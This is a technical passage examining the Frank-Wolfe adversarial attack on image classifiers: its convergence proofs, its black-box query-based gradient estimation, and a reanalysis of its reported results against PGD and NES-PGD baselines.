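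With momentum, v_t minimizes the inner product with m_t instead of g_t. Comparing v_t with the point the oracle would have returned for g_t shows that the mismatch adds at most D‖g_t − m_t‖₂ to the inner product. The next task is to show that the running average stays close to the current gradient. From the definition of m_t,

$$g_t - m_t = \beta\,(g_t-g_{t-1}) + \beta\,(g_{t-1}-m_{t-1}).$$

Consecutive iterates are at most γD apart, so consecutive gradients differ by at most γLD. The error starts at zero, because m_0 = g_0. Applying the identity repeatedly gives

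$$\|g_t-m_t\|_2 \le \gamma LD\,(\beta+\beta^2+\dots+\beta^t) \le \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\gamma LD.$$

Chen and colleagues round the last fraction up to 1/(1−β). With their version, the one-step inequality becomes

$$f_{t+1} \le f_t - \gamma G_t + \tfrac12 C_\beta LD^2\gamma^2,\qquad C_\beta=\frac{3-\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

Adding this up over T steps cancels all the intermediate losses. The total decrease cannot exceed h, so

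$$\min_t G_t \le \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}G_t \le \frac{h}{\gamma T}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,C_\beta LD^2.$$

A small γ makes the first term large, and a large γ makes the second term large. The best compromise is γ = √(2h/(C_β L D² T)), which gives the theorem:

$$\min_t G_t \le \sqrt{\frac{2C_\beta LD^2\,h}{T}}.$$

To halve this bound, the attacker has to take four times as many steps.

### Why the theorem does not explain momentum

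Summing the series exactly, without the rounding, changes the constant to

$$1+\frac{2\beta}{1-\beta}=\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

| β | Published constant | Constant from the exact sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 201 | 199 |

When β = 0, the exact version reduces to the ordinary Frank-Wolfe bound, while the published one still has an unnecessary factor of 3. Both constants grow with β. At β = 0.9, the value that worked best in the experiments, guaranteeing a given gap takes 19 times as many steps under the exact version as it does without momentum.

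This does not mean that momentum harms the attack. The proof treats any difference between m_t and g_t as a worst-case error, so the bound does not reflect any steadying effect momentum has on the steps. Chen and colleagues claim only that momentum speeds up convergence in experiments. They present their theorem as an extension of Simon Lacoste-Julien's 2016 proof that the classic method with adaptive step sizes converges on nonconvex functions. The extension covers momentum but does not improve on the 1/√T rate, which the same proof gives with β = 0.

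### Putting numbers in

The ImageNet classifier takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels, so d is 268,203. Opposite corners of the ℓ∞ ball differ by 2ε in every entry, and with ε = 0.05 this gives

$$D^2 = 4\varepsilon^2 d \approx 2{,}682.$$

Chen and colleagues do not report L or the excess loss, so take L = 1 and h = 10 for illustration. With β = 0.9 and T = 5, the prescribed step size is

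$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 10}{21\times 2{,}682\times 5}}\approx 0.008.$$

The experiments used a step size of 0.1, about twelve times as large. With these values, that makes the bound about 2,836. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, (γ/2)C_β L D². With a fixed step size, this term does not shrink as T grows, so the bound never approaches zero.

Even with the prescribed step, the bound after five steps is about 475, which is weaker than a bound that already holds at the original image. Smoothness alone gives

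$$G_0 \le \frac{h}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{2}LD^2\quad\text{for every }\gamma\text{ between 0 and 1},$$

because a single step toward the oracle's output cannot lower the loss by more than h. Choosing the best γ yields G_0 ≤ √(2LD²h), or about 232 here.

The theorem multiplies the quantity under that square root by C_β/T, so it improves on the starting bound only when T exceeds C_β. This holds for any L and h with h ≤ LD²/2. With β = 0.9, the attack needs more than 21 steps before the theorem improves on the starting bound, but the attacks in the experiments averaged fewer than five steps.

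Summing only the terms that occur tightens the bound slightly, because the momentum error does not fully build up in five steps. The constant falls to about 4.3, and the resulting bound is about 8% below the starting one. Lowering the published bound to a gap of 1 would take about 1.1 million steps.

A smaller L would make the prescribed step larger, and L would have to be about 0.007 for the step to equal 0.1. Without a measurement of L, nobody can say how far the experiments were from the theorem's conditions.

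### Stationary does not mean misclassified

The theorem applies to the iterate with the smallest gap, which need not be the last one or the one with the lowest loss. It also has an indexing error. The statement covers iterates 1 to T, but the sum in the proof runs from 0 to T − 1, so the iterate with the smallest gap could be the unperturbed image.

An untargeted attack with cross-entropy can converge by the theorem's measure without changing the label. If the gradient rounds to zero at the original image, the computed Frank-Wolfe gap is also zero, so the attack counts as converged before its first step. Other stationary points may also leave the label unchanged, and projected gradient can get stuck at them too.

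An attack can also succeed far from any stationary point. With a constant γ, the ceiling of ε(1 − (1−γ)^K) on the perturbation size after K steps implies that

$$G(\delta_K) \ge \varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^K\,\|\nabla f\|_1.$$

For the ImageNet settings and five steps, (1−γ)^K is 0.59, so the gap is still at least 59% of what it would be for an unperturbed image with the same gradient. Yet all of the Frank-Wolfe attacks in that experiment produced the target label, so their success did not depend on reaching the kind of point the theorem describes.

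### Smoothness and the dimension

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged, so their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Two images on either side of such a kink can be arbitrarily close and still have clearly different gradients, so no finite L works for the whole threat set. The MNIST classifier in the experiments contains both ReLU units and max-pooling, which also creates kinks.

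Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness assumption does not hold for neural networks in general. They defend it by citing Santurkar and colleagues (2018), who found that batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals, makes the loss much smoother. That finding concerned changes to a layer's weights, but Chen and colleagues argue in a footnote that it carries over to images because the inputs and the first layer's weights play symmetric roles in backpropagation.

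This is a reason to expect the gradient to change more gently in practice, but it doesn't show that L is finite. When a trained network classifies images, batch normalization usually applies a fixed rescaling, which can move the kinks but not remove them.

The bound also depends on the number of pixels through D² = 4ε²d. Part of that dependence comes from measuring an ℓ∞ ball with a Euclidean ruler. Khademi and Silveti-Falls define smoothness for any norm, using the dual norm for gradients. For ℓ∞ the condition is

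$$\|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(z)\|_1 \le L_\infty\,\|y-z\|_\infty.$$

The ball's diameter in the ℓ∞ norm is 2ε, regardless of the number of pixels. The same proof works with 4ε²L_∞ in place of LD², so the formula no longer contains d.

The factor of d may reappear in L_∞, which can be anywhere between L and dL. If f curves along only one pixel value, as in f = δ₁²/2, both constants are 1, and the quantity in the bound falls from 2,682 to 0.01. If f curves equally along every pixel value, as in f = ‖δ‖₂²/2, L is still 1 but L_∞ is d, so the bound does not change. The same happens when f curves along a single direction that spreads evenly over all the pixels. Image classifiers are probably closer to these last two cases, since FGSM works by adding up small effects from many pixels.

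### The same guarantee for projected gradient

Consider exact-gradient PGD with step size 1/L, and let s_t be the Euclidean length of step t. The projection ensures that ⟨g_t, δ_t − δ_{t+1}⟩ is at least L s_t². Together with smoothness, this means that each step lowers the loss by at least L s_t²/2. The total decrease is at most h, so at least one of the first T steps has length

$$s_t \le \sqrt{\frac{2h}{LT}}.$$

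A short step implies a small gap. Using properties of projections that Buzaglo and Kornowski (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*, collect for their own proofs, one can show that the gap after the step is at most 2LD s_t. So at least one iterate has

$$G \le 2\sqrt{\frac{2LD^2h}{T}}.$$

The rate is again 1/√T. The factor in front is 2, compared with 1 for ordinary Frank-Wolfe and about 4.6 for the published momentum theorem at β = 0.9.

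The usual measure for projected gradient is L s_t, the step length multiplied by L. It is zero at the same stationary points as the gap, and its bound, √(2Lh/T), does not contain D. Projected gradient's guarantee keeps its 1/√T rate when restated as a bound on the gap. But Frank-Wolfe's guarantee weakens to a rate of T^(−1/4) when converted to the projected-gradient measure with a lemma of Buzaglo and Kornowski, which bounds that measure by √(L × gap).

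For ℓ∞ attacks, however, the relevant comparison is with sign-step PGD, and the Frank-Wolfe proof needs only a small change to cover it. A sign step of size η followed by clipping minimizes ⟨v, g_t⟩ over the points of the threat set that are within η of δ_t in every entry. One of those points lies a fraction η/(2ε) of the way from δ_t to the Frank-Wolfe oracle's output. Moving there would lower the linear approximation by that fraction of G_t, and the clipped sign step does at least as well. Its squared Euclidean length is at most dη². Writing γ for η/(2ε) gives

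$$f_{t+1} \le f_t-\gamma G_t+\tfrac12 LD^2\gamma^2.$$

This inequality is the same as the one for Frank-Wolfe without momentum, so the rest of the proof and the final bound are also the same, including the constants. On a smooth loss, the theory gives no reason to expect Frank-Wolfe to need fewer steps than the PGD attack that people use in practice.

### What newer theory removes

Choosing the step size from the theorem requires both L and the excess loss. For a targeted attack with cross-entropy, the initial loss is an upper limit on the excess, because the loss cannot be negative, but L remains unknown. Khademi and Silveti-Falls remove the need to know either one. At each iteration, their method estimates a local L from the last two gradients,

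$$L_t = \frac{\|g_t-g_{t-1}\|_*}{\|\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}\|},$$

plus a tiny constant for numerical stability, where the star marks the dual norm. The step size is the gap divided by L_t times the squared distance from δ_t to v_t, with a maximum of 1. If the loss does not fall as far as L_t predicts, the method raises the estimate, typically by doubling it, and tries a shorter step. Each check needs another forward pass but no new gradient.

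The proof shows that the loss never increases and that the smallest gap shrinks at the same 1/√T rate on nonconvex functions, but it still assumes that L is finite. The method does not use momentum. Near a kink in a ReLU network, the estimate of L could grow without limit and the steps could become extremely short, so the proof would not guarantee this rate.

The adaptive steps did help on a sparse regression problem with 10,000 variables. Two versions reached the target accuracy in 331 and 343 iterations, while the schedule 2/(k+2) had not reached it after 3,000. But that problem is convex, and an attack that ends after five steps leaves little room to benefit from better tuning.

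Faster rates are available for convex functions. The original method's loss approaches the minimum at a rate of 1/T, which Bomze and colleagues note is the best possible rate for it when the solution lies on the boundary. *Adaptive Conditional Gradient Sliding* (Takahashi, 2026) proves a rate of 1/T² for a different projection-free method, which also sets its own step sizes. This method uses each gradient for several oracle calls, which would suit an ℓ∞ attack because the gradient takes far more computation than the oracle. However, the proof requires convexity, so it gives no guarantee for a neural network's loss.

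Buzaglo and Kornowski assume neither convexity nor smoothness, and they name adversarial attacks among the problems that motivate their work. They assume that the gradients are bounded, which holds for a ReLU network on a bounded set of images. They also assume that f is differentiable, but note that averaging it over an arbitrarily small ball removes this restriction.

Without smoothness, the ordinary gap may never become small, even near a minimum. For example, f(z) = |z| on the interval from −1 to 1 has its minimum at 0. At any positive z the slope is 1 and the gap is 1 + z, so the gap stays above 1 however close z gets to 0. Buzaglo and Kornowski therefore use a weaker measure, the Goldstein version of the gap, which can replace the gradient at a point with any weighted average of gradients within a distance ρ. When z is less than ρ from 0, equal weights on the slopes −1 and 1 give an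 average of zero, so this version of the gap is zero.

Their projection-free method differs from the Frank-Wolfe attack. It works in long rounds, collects gradients at random points near the start of each round, and uses many small Frank-Wolfe steps to decide where to look next. For a fixed ρ, the expected gap shrinks like T^(−1/3), where T is the number of gradients. They also prove that no method in a broad class, with or without projection, can improve on this rate when the gradients are noisy. For a closely related measure, they cite a 2026 result by Kornowski showing that exact gradients do not improve the rate either.

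The formulas require about 97,000 gradients per round, and about 100 million in total, to guarantee an expected gap of 1 on the ImageNet ball. This assumes h = 10, ρ = 1 and gradients of length at most 1. There are also almost 400,000 oracle calls per gradient.

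## How does it work when the attacker sees only output scores?

An attacker who sees only confidence scores cannot compute the gradient that starts each Frank-Wolfe step. Chen and colleagues replace it with an estimate and otherwise keep the same algorithm. The main burden is now the number of queries, meaning images submitted to the classifier. They do not address attackers who see only the winning label, who would need a different loss function.

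### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

Write z for the current image x + δ_t. The attacker draws b random directions u_1, …, u_b, moves a short distance μ both ways along each one, and computes the loss at the two ends:

$$q = \frac{d}{2\mu b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\big[f(z+\mu u_i)-f(z-\mu u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

Here the directions u_i are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. If f is linear with gradient g, each difference equals 2μ⟨g, u_i⟩. The vector ⟨g, u_i⟩u_i averages to g/d, so the factor d in front is needed to recover g.

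The other option is to draw every entry of u from a standard normal distribution. The length of u is then about √d, so the formula no longer needs the factor d. This version closely resembles the estimator in the NES attack (named after natural evolution strategies), which Chen and colleagues use as a baseline.

For a curved loss, the estimate is correct on average for a slightly blurred version of f. In one dimension, let f_μ(z) be the average of f between z − μ and z + μ. Its slope is exactly

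$$f_\mu'(z)=\frac{f(z+\mu)-f(z-\mu)}{2\mu},$$

which is the estimator with d = 1. In higher dimensions, f_μ is the average of f over a ball of radius μ. Shifting the ball slightly changes that average only through the values of f on its surface, which gives

$$\nabla f_\mu(z)=\frac{d}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(z+\mu u)\,u\big].$$

The factor d/μ is the ratio of the ball's surface area to its volume. Since u and −u are equally likely, the two-sided estimator has the same average as the one-sided estimator. With Gaussian directions, the smoothing averages over a Gaussian distribution instead of a ball.

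### Bias and noise

The gradient of the blurred loss is the average of the true gradient over the ball of radius μ. If the true gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, this average differs from the gradient at the ball's center by at most μL. Chen and colleagues use the weaker bound μLd/2 in their proof, which is about 134,000 times as large for their ImageNet inputs. A Gaussian probe is about √d times as long for the same μ, so its bias can be as large as μL√d.

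A shorter probe reduces the bias but leaves most of the noise. For very short probes, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|q-g\|_2^2=\frac{d-1}{b}\|g\|_2^2\ \text{(sphere)},\qquad \frac{d+1}{b}\|g\|_2^2\ \text{(Gaussian)}.$$

The Gaussian formula is a special case of a lemma in *An Enhanced Zeroth-Order Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Framework for Constrained Finite-Sum Optimization* (Ye, Hang and colleagues, 2025). With longer probes, curvature adds another error, which Chen and colleagues bound by μ²L²d²/(2b). Shortening the probes removes this error, but only sampling more directions reduces the remaining error.

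The experiments used b = 25. With d = 268,203, the noise in one estimate is then about 104 times as long as the gradient.

The attack can still make progress because the ℓ∞ oracle uses only the signs of the entries, and there are many entries. Suppose for simplicity that all gradient entries have the same magnitude m. Each estimated sign is right about 50.4% of the time. Over 268,203 entries, this advantage over chance lowers the linear approximation of the loss by about 2,066εm, or 0.8% of what FGSM achieves with the true gradient.

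The attacker could instead use those 50 queries to measure 25 individual pixel values and move only those, which would lower the approximation by just 25εm. ZOO, a 2017 attack that Chen and colleagues also tested, probes individual pixels this way.

The 2018 version of the Frank-Wolfe attack used μ = 0.01 for ℓ∞. A sphere probe of that length changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00002, while a Gaussian probe with the same μ changes it by about 0.01. Yet the two options needed almost the same number of queries on the ImageNet classifier Inception V3, 22,313 and 22,424. However, an 8-bit image cannot record the sphere probe because its changes are far smaller than one brightness level.

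### The black-box algorithm and its theorem

In each step of the 2020 algorithm, the attacker draws b directions, submits 2b images and computes the gradient estimate q_t. This estimate replaces the true gradient in the running average, and the rest of the step is the same as in the white-box attack. In the experiments, the attack stops as soon as the classifier gives the target label.

Chen and colleagues prove that the expected Frank-Wolfe gap shrinks at the same 1/√T rate as in the white-box case. Their theorem sets the number of directions to b = Td and the probe length to μ = 1/(d√T). The reason for such a large b is easiest to see without momentum. Putting q_t in place of the gradient in the white-box proof adds one term to the bound:

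$$D\;\mathbb{E}\|g_t-q_t\|_2 .$$

Taking more steps does not shrink this term. The noise has a length of about √(d/b)‖g‖, so setting b = Td reduces it to about ‖g‖/√T, which matches the rate of the other terms.

Five steps on an ImageNet-sized input would therefore take T²d directions, or about 6.7 million, and 13.4 million evaluations, since each direction needs two. Chen and colleagues describe the query complexity as linear in d, which is correct for a fixed T. But the theorem's setting uses T times as many evaluations per step as measuring every pixel value separately, which takes only 2d, about 536,000, and gives nearly the exact gradient.

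The guarantee does not cover the experiments. With b = 25, the extra term is about 104 times D‖g‖, but the gap can never exceed D‖g‖. The bound is uninformative for any b below roughly d. The theorem requires 268,203 directions for a single step, while the experiments allow only 50,000 queries for a whole attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 version that b = 25 is much lower than their theory suggests.

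The prescribed probe length is also impractically short. For T = 5 it is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the two losses in a pair would typically differ by about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times the length of the gradient. Near a loss of 10, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so rounding would usually erase the difference. The tighter bias bound above fixes this by allowing μ = 1/√(dT), about 0.0009, without changing the rate.

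The constants also need correcting, because the 2018 proof bounds ‖g‖ by starting from the gradient at an all-black image and assuming that the current image's length is at most D. On ImageNet, D is about 52, but a uniform mid-grey image has length 259. Replacing D with √d in that step fixes the argument but makes the bound larger.

### What the experiments found

The 2020 experiments tested targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images and 250 ImageNet images, with a limit of 50,000 queries per image. The baselines were NES-PGD, which runs PGD with gradients estimated by NES, and Bandit, a 2018 attack that keeps a running estimate of the gradient across steps and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

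| ImageNet attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe, Gaussian directions | 98.4% | 15,099 |
| NES-PGD | 88.0% | 26,303 |
| Bandit | 72.0% | 27,173 |

Out of 250 images, Frank-Wolfe succeeded on 246, NES-PGD on 220 and Bandit on 180. Chen and colleagues claim that Frank-Wolfe also had the best black-box performance among the attacks they compared on MNIST.

The averages appear to count each failed attack as using the full query limit. In the 2018 version, Chen and colleagues restrict the average perturbation size to successful attacks, but not the average query count. ZOO's result in that version also suggests this, since it averaged 49,495 queries under a limit of 50,000 and succeeded on only 2.4% of images. If the 2020 averages were calculated the same way, successful attacks took about 14,500 queries with Frank-Wolfe, 23,100 with NES-PGD and 18,300 with Bandit.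 Frank-Wolfe would still be well ahead, and Bandit's poor average would reflect its many failures.

The same correction changes the 2018 results much more. All of these tests were targeted ℓ∞ attacks on 500 images with ε = 0.05.

| 2018 test | Query limit | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 500,000 | Frank-Wolfe, Gaussian | 100% | 22,424 | 22,424 |
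| Inception V3 | 500,000 | NES-PGD | 98.0% | 34,062 | about 24,600 |
| ResNet V2 | 50,000 | Frank-Wolfe, Gaussian | 91.6% | 20,005 | about 17,300 |
| ResNet V2 | 50,000 | NES-PGD | 90.4% | 20,914 | about 17,800 |

On Inception V3, NES-PGD failed on ten images. At 500,000 queries each, those failures raise its average by 10,000 queries, which accounts for most of the gap between it and the Frank-Wolfe attack. On ResNet V2, the two attacks were almost tied.

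The ℓ2 results show the same pattern. With the larger query limit on Inception V3, Frank-Wolfe succeeded on every image and averaged 45,156 queries, while NES-PGD succeeded on 96.7% of images and averaged 58,922. With the limit of 50,000 queries on ResNet V2, the success rates were 58.8% for Frank-Wolfe and 58.0% for NES-PGD.

Frank-Wolfe's clear advantage appears only in the 2020 version. In the 2018 version, NES-PGD needed about 900 more queries than Frank-Wolfe on ResNet V2. By 2020 the gap on ImageNet had grown to 11,200 queries, as Frank-Wolfe's average fell by about 4,900 and NES-PGD's rose by about 5,400. The test images and tuning changed between versions, so the comparison is rough, but nearly half of the later advantage comes from NES-PGD doing worse than in the same team's earlier test.

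### Does the Frank-Wolfe step explain the advantage?

Besides the Frank-Wolfe average, the 2020 attack on ImageNet differs from NES-PGD in its momentum (β = 0.999) and its decaying step size (γ_t = 0.8/√t). It uses 15,099 queries on average, or about 300 steps at 50 queries per step, so momentum that high can combine information from the entire attack.

The settings that Chen and colleagues list for NES-PGD include neither momentum nor step decay. They say that the remaining parameters follow the original papers, and the NES attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses momentum, so the NES-PGD baseline may have used it too. There is no sign that its step size decayed.

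A simplified calculation suggests that these features matter a great deal. It again assumes that all gradient entries have the same magnitude, and also that the gradient stays fixed during the attack. The useful movement is the average distance that pixel values have moved in the right direction. Dividing it by ε gives the fraction of FGSM's predicted decrease that the attack has achieved.

Without momentum, each oracle answer has a useful movement of only 0.8% of ε. The Frank-Wolfe perturbation is a weighted average of these answers, so its expected useful movement can't exceed 0.8% of ε, however many steps the attack takes. PGD adds its steps instead of averaging them, so a slight tendency toward the right sign can build up until clipping stops it.

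| Update, with b = 25 | Approximate useful movement after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe, no momentum | 0.8% of ε |
| PGD, no momentum, step 0.01 | 3% of ε |
| PGD, no momentum, step 0.002 | 9% of ε |
| Frank-Wolfe, β = 0.999, running average started at zero | 13% of ε |

The ordinary Frank-Wolfe step performs worst here because it averages the oracle's answers, which is a handicap when the gradient estimates are noisy. Momentum more than makes up for this by combining the estimates before the oracle reduces them to signs. After 300 steps, the running average draws on 7,500 directions, and about 56.6% of its signs are correct. PGD gets much of the same benefit from smaller steps. NES-PGD used a constant step of 0.01 in the 2018 ℓ∞ tests, so a decaying step might have helped it considerably.

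Momentum only works this well if the running average starts at zero. Starting it at the first estimate, as the white-box algorithm does, would leave that estimate with 74% of the weight after 300 steps, and its noise would dominate the average. Starting at zero makes the average too short at first, but the oracle's output doesn't depend on its length.

The 2018 attack had no momentum but avoided the same ceiling by calling the oracle over a ball 30 times as large. With γ = 0.03/√t, each sign step had size 0.045/√t, while the pull toward the original image removed only a fraction 0.03/√t of the current perturbation. This is close to PGD with a decaying step, and on ResNet V2 the attack performed about as well as NES-PGD. The 2020 version's sign step is almost the same size, 0.04/√t. It differs mainly in its momentum and its much stronger pull toward the original image, and by the calculation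 above the stronger pull should have made the attack worse.

There is some evidence against giving momentum all the credit. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) includes an independent test of NES with tuned momentum, on targeted ImageNet attacks:

| β | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 16,977 | 13,375 |
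| 0.7 | 99.7% | 16,284 | 12,650 |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 16,725 | 13,525 |

The choice of β made little difference within this range. This fits with PGD already averaging out noise as its steps add up, so adding β = 0.999 to NES-PGD might help it less than it helps Frank-Wolfe. Bandit also reuses information from earlier steps and had the lowest success rate in the 2020 test.

The NES-PGD baseline may have been poorly tuned. In the same table, a tuned NES attack reached a 99.7% success rate with an average of 16,284 queries, close to Frank-Wolfe's 98.4% with 15,099 and far better than the 88.0% with 26,303 that Chen and colleagues report for NES-PGD. The radius, query limit, classifier and images may all differ between the two tests, and a higher query limit alone would raise the success rate. Still, most of Frank-Wolfe's lead could plausibly disappear against a better-tuned baseline. Running NES-PGD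 with the same momentum and step decay, and Frank-Wolfe without momentum, on the same images would settle whether it does.

### Other zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe methods

In 2018, before Chen and colleagues, Balasubramanian and Ghadimi proved a rate for Frank-Wolfe without gradients on nonconvex functions. Their method uses Gaussian directions and one-sided differences, which compare each probe with the current point. Like Chen and colleagues' method, it needs on the order of dT directions per step. To bring the gap down to a target τ, it needs on the order of d/τ⁴ queries. The theorem of Chen and colleagues gives the same figure, since T grows like 1/τ² and the total is T²d.

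Later work mostly concerns losses averaged over many examples. For attacks, this means finding one universal perturbation that fools a classifier on n images at once. Ye and colleagues compare the query requirements for nonconvex functions, up to constant factors:

| Method | Total queries | Average queries per step |
|---|---|---|
| Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018) | d/τ⁴ | dT |
| Sahu, Zaheer and Kar (2019) | d^(4/3)/τ⁴ | constant |
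| Huang, Tao and Chen (2020) | d√n/τ² | d√n |
| Ye and colleagues (2025) | d^(3/2)√n/τ² | √(nd) |

Sahu, Zaheer and Kar use a single random direction per step, so each step takes few queries but the whole attack takes more. Huang, Tao and Chen, in *Accelerated Stochastic Gradient-Free and Projection-Free Methods*, reuse earlier gradient information to reduce the noise from sampling a few examples at a time. Every √n steps they measure the gradient almost exactly, which takes 2·n·d queries for n examples with d input dimensions.

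Ye and colleagues want to avoid those expensive steps. They point out that noise is a persistent problem under constraints, because the gradient is often nonzero even at the best allowed point, and the noise in a fresh estimate is proportional to the gradient's length. Their method keeps a stored estimate s_t and corrects it only along the directions just probed. Ignoring the error from finite probe length, the correction is

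$$s_{t+1}=s_t+\frac{1}{d+b+1}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\langle g_{t+1}-s_t,\;u_i\rangle\,u_i .$$

The attacker can do this without knowing g_{t+1}, since a pair of queries measures ⟨g_{t+1}, u_i⟩. The noise in the correction depends on how far the stored estimate is from the current gradient, so it shrinks as the estimate improves. With ordinary momentum, each new estimate adds noise proportional to the size of the whole gradient.

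The improvement is slow in high dimensions. For a fixed gradient, each correction multiplies the expected squared error by 1 − b/(d+b+1). On an ImageNet-sized input, halving that error takes about 372,000 queries for any batch size b much smaller than d.

For an attack on a single image, n is 1, so there are no examples to sample. Ordinary Frank-Wolfe, measuring all d gradient entries at every step, then needs on the order of d/τ² queries, fewer than the d^(3/2)/τ² of Ye and colleagues. The advantage of their method is that no step requires measuring all d entries. The √n in their total also holds only if the averaged loss is smoother than the individual losses by a factor of at least n^(1/4). Otherwise, one term grows in proportion to n.

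They tested universal ℓ2 attacks on an MNIST network with 99.4% accuracy, using 1,131 images of the digit 1, and on a CIFAR-10 network with 91.3% accuracy, using 45,628 images from all ten classes. For a given number of queries, their method had the highest success rate on both networks, and the method of Huang, Tao and Chen was a close second on MNIST. The success rate of a stochastic method from Sahu, Zaheer and Kar rose quickly at first and then stalled.

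All the baselines in that experiment are Frank-Wolfe methods, so it can't show whether Frank-Wolfe beats PGD. Its ℓ2 budget is also unusual because the perturbation's length is not the distance between the original and adversarial images. Ye and colleagues apply the perturbation after an inverse-tanh transformation and then transform back, which keeps pixel values in range. The same perturbation therefore changes mid-grey pixels much more than nearly black or white ones.

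Reducing noise also helps attacks that don't use Frank-Wolfe. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces ZoAR, a variance-reduced gradient estimator, and tests it in attacks on an MNIST classifier. With one update rule, the standard estimator needed 5.92 times as many iterations as ZoAR to succeed. The gain was smaller with a second update rule that already reduces variance. These results are measured in iterations, so they don't directly show how many queries ZoAR saves.

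Frank-Wolfe's query counts are hard to compare with those of current score-based attacks. AutoAttack needed 5,344 forward passes per image on one robust CIFAR-10 model, mostly for Square Attack, or about a third of Frank-Wolfe's average on ImageNet. But AutoAttack had to produce any wrong label on small images from a robust model, while Frank-Wolfe had to produce a chosen label on large images from an undefended one. The closest available comparison is still the tuned NES attack from 2019, which needed about as many queries as Frank-Wolfe.

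## Does it need fewer steps and smaller perturbations than PGD?

In their 2020 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that Frank-Wolfe needed fewer steps and smaller perturbations than PGD. They attacked two normally trained classifiers within an ℓ∞ ball, with a random wrong label as the target for each image. They used 1,000 images to test a six-layer MNIST network with 99.3% accuracy, and 250 to test Inception V3, which has 78.0% accuracy on ImageNet.

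| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Average steps | Average perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 |
| | PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 |
| | MI-FGSM | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 |
| | Frank-Wolfe | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | FGSM | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| | PGD | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| | MI-FGSM | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| | Frank-Wolfe | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

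Frank-Wolfe's perturbations were 61% smaller than PGD's on ImageNet but only 8% smaller on MNIST. Frank-Wolfe's tuned γ was 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.5 on MNIST, and PGD's tuned step size was 0.03 on ImageNet and 0.1 on MNIST.

### Does projection push PGD to the boundary?

Chen and colleagues attribute PGD's large perturbations to projection and Frank-Wolfe's small ones to its pull toward the original image. They call PGD "aggressive" and Frank-Wolfe "conservative".

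Clipping to the ball never makes a perturbation larger. For example, PGD might clip a pixel change from 0.06 to 0.05. PGD reaches the boundary because its steps are long enough, and if it changes the label before then, it never needs to clip.

The stopping rule therefore matters. In the 2018 version, Chen and colleagues say that they stop every attack as soon as it succeeds, and the fractional step averages in the 2020 results fit the same rule. The final size then depends on how far the attack moves per step and how soon the label changes. Chen and colleagues do not calculate how far their settings let each attack go. For Frank-Wolfe, the limit after t steps is the ceiling derived earlier, and PGD has a similar one:

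$$\text{Frank-Wolfe: } \varepsilon\big(1-(1-\gamma)^t\big),\qquad \text{PGD: } \min(\varepsilon,\ \eta t).$$

An attack reaches these limits if at least one pixel value has room to move and its sign stays the same. This will almost always happen in an ImageNet input. The limits for ε = 0.05 are as follows.

| Steps | Frank-Wolfe, γ = 0.1 | PGD, step 0.005 | PGD, step 0.01 | PGD, step 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
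| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.0205 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.0285 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.0439 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

For Frank-Wolfe's average of 4.8 steps, the formula gives 0.0198, and the measured average was 0.019. Averaging explains part of this small difference. The limit rises more slowly with each step, so the average limit over runs of different lengths is slightly lower than the limit at their average length.

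PGD's result is just as predictable. If 5% of its runs had succeeded on the first step, with a perturbation of size 0.03, and the rest had continued to the boundary, the average would have been 0.049, as reported.

With these settings, any Frank-Wolfe attack that succeeds within eight steps produces a perturbation smaller than 0.03, the size of PGD's perturbation after its first step. PGD therefore had almost no chance of returning a perturbation as small as Frank-Wolfe's average, however close the nearest adversarial example was.

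The grid search could not correct this because its smallest PGD step was 0.01, which reaches the boundary in five steps. With a step of 0.005, the same as Frank-Wolfe's first, PGD would have produced a perturbation of at most 0.024 after 4.8 steps. Nobody has shown that PGD would succeed that quickly with such short steps, but if it did, the pull toward the original image would explain only about 0.004 of the 0.030 difference in perturbation size.

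MNIST gives a fairer comparison, because Frank-Wolfe's first step is 0.15 and PGD's is 0.1. After 3.3 steps, Frank-Wolfe's perturbation can be at most 0.270, again not far above the measured 0.256. If it had needed 6.2 steps, as PGD did, the limit would have been 0.296, which would have allowed perturbations as large as PGD's. So on MNIST, Frank-Wolfe's perturbations are probably smaller because it finishes in fewer steps.

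The advantage should therefore shrink when an attack needs more steps. Chen and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where both methods took nearly 16 steps. The average perturbation was 7.48 brightness levels for Frank-Wolfe and 7.49 for PGD, out of a possible 8.

### How much of the speed comes from momentum?

MI-FGSM, the sign-step attack with momentum, helps to separate the effect of momentum from that of averaging.

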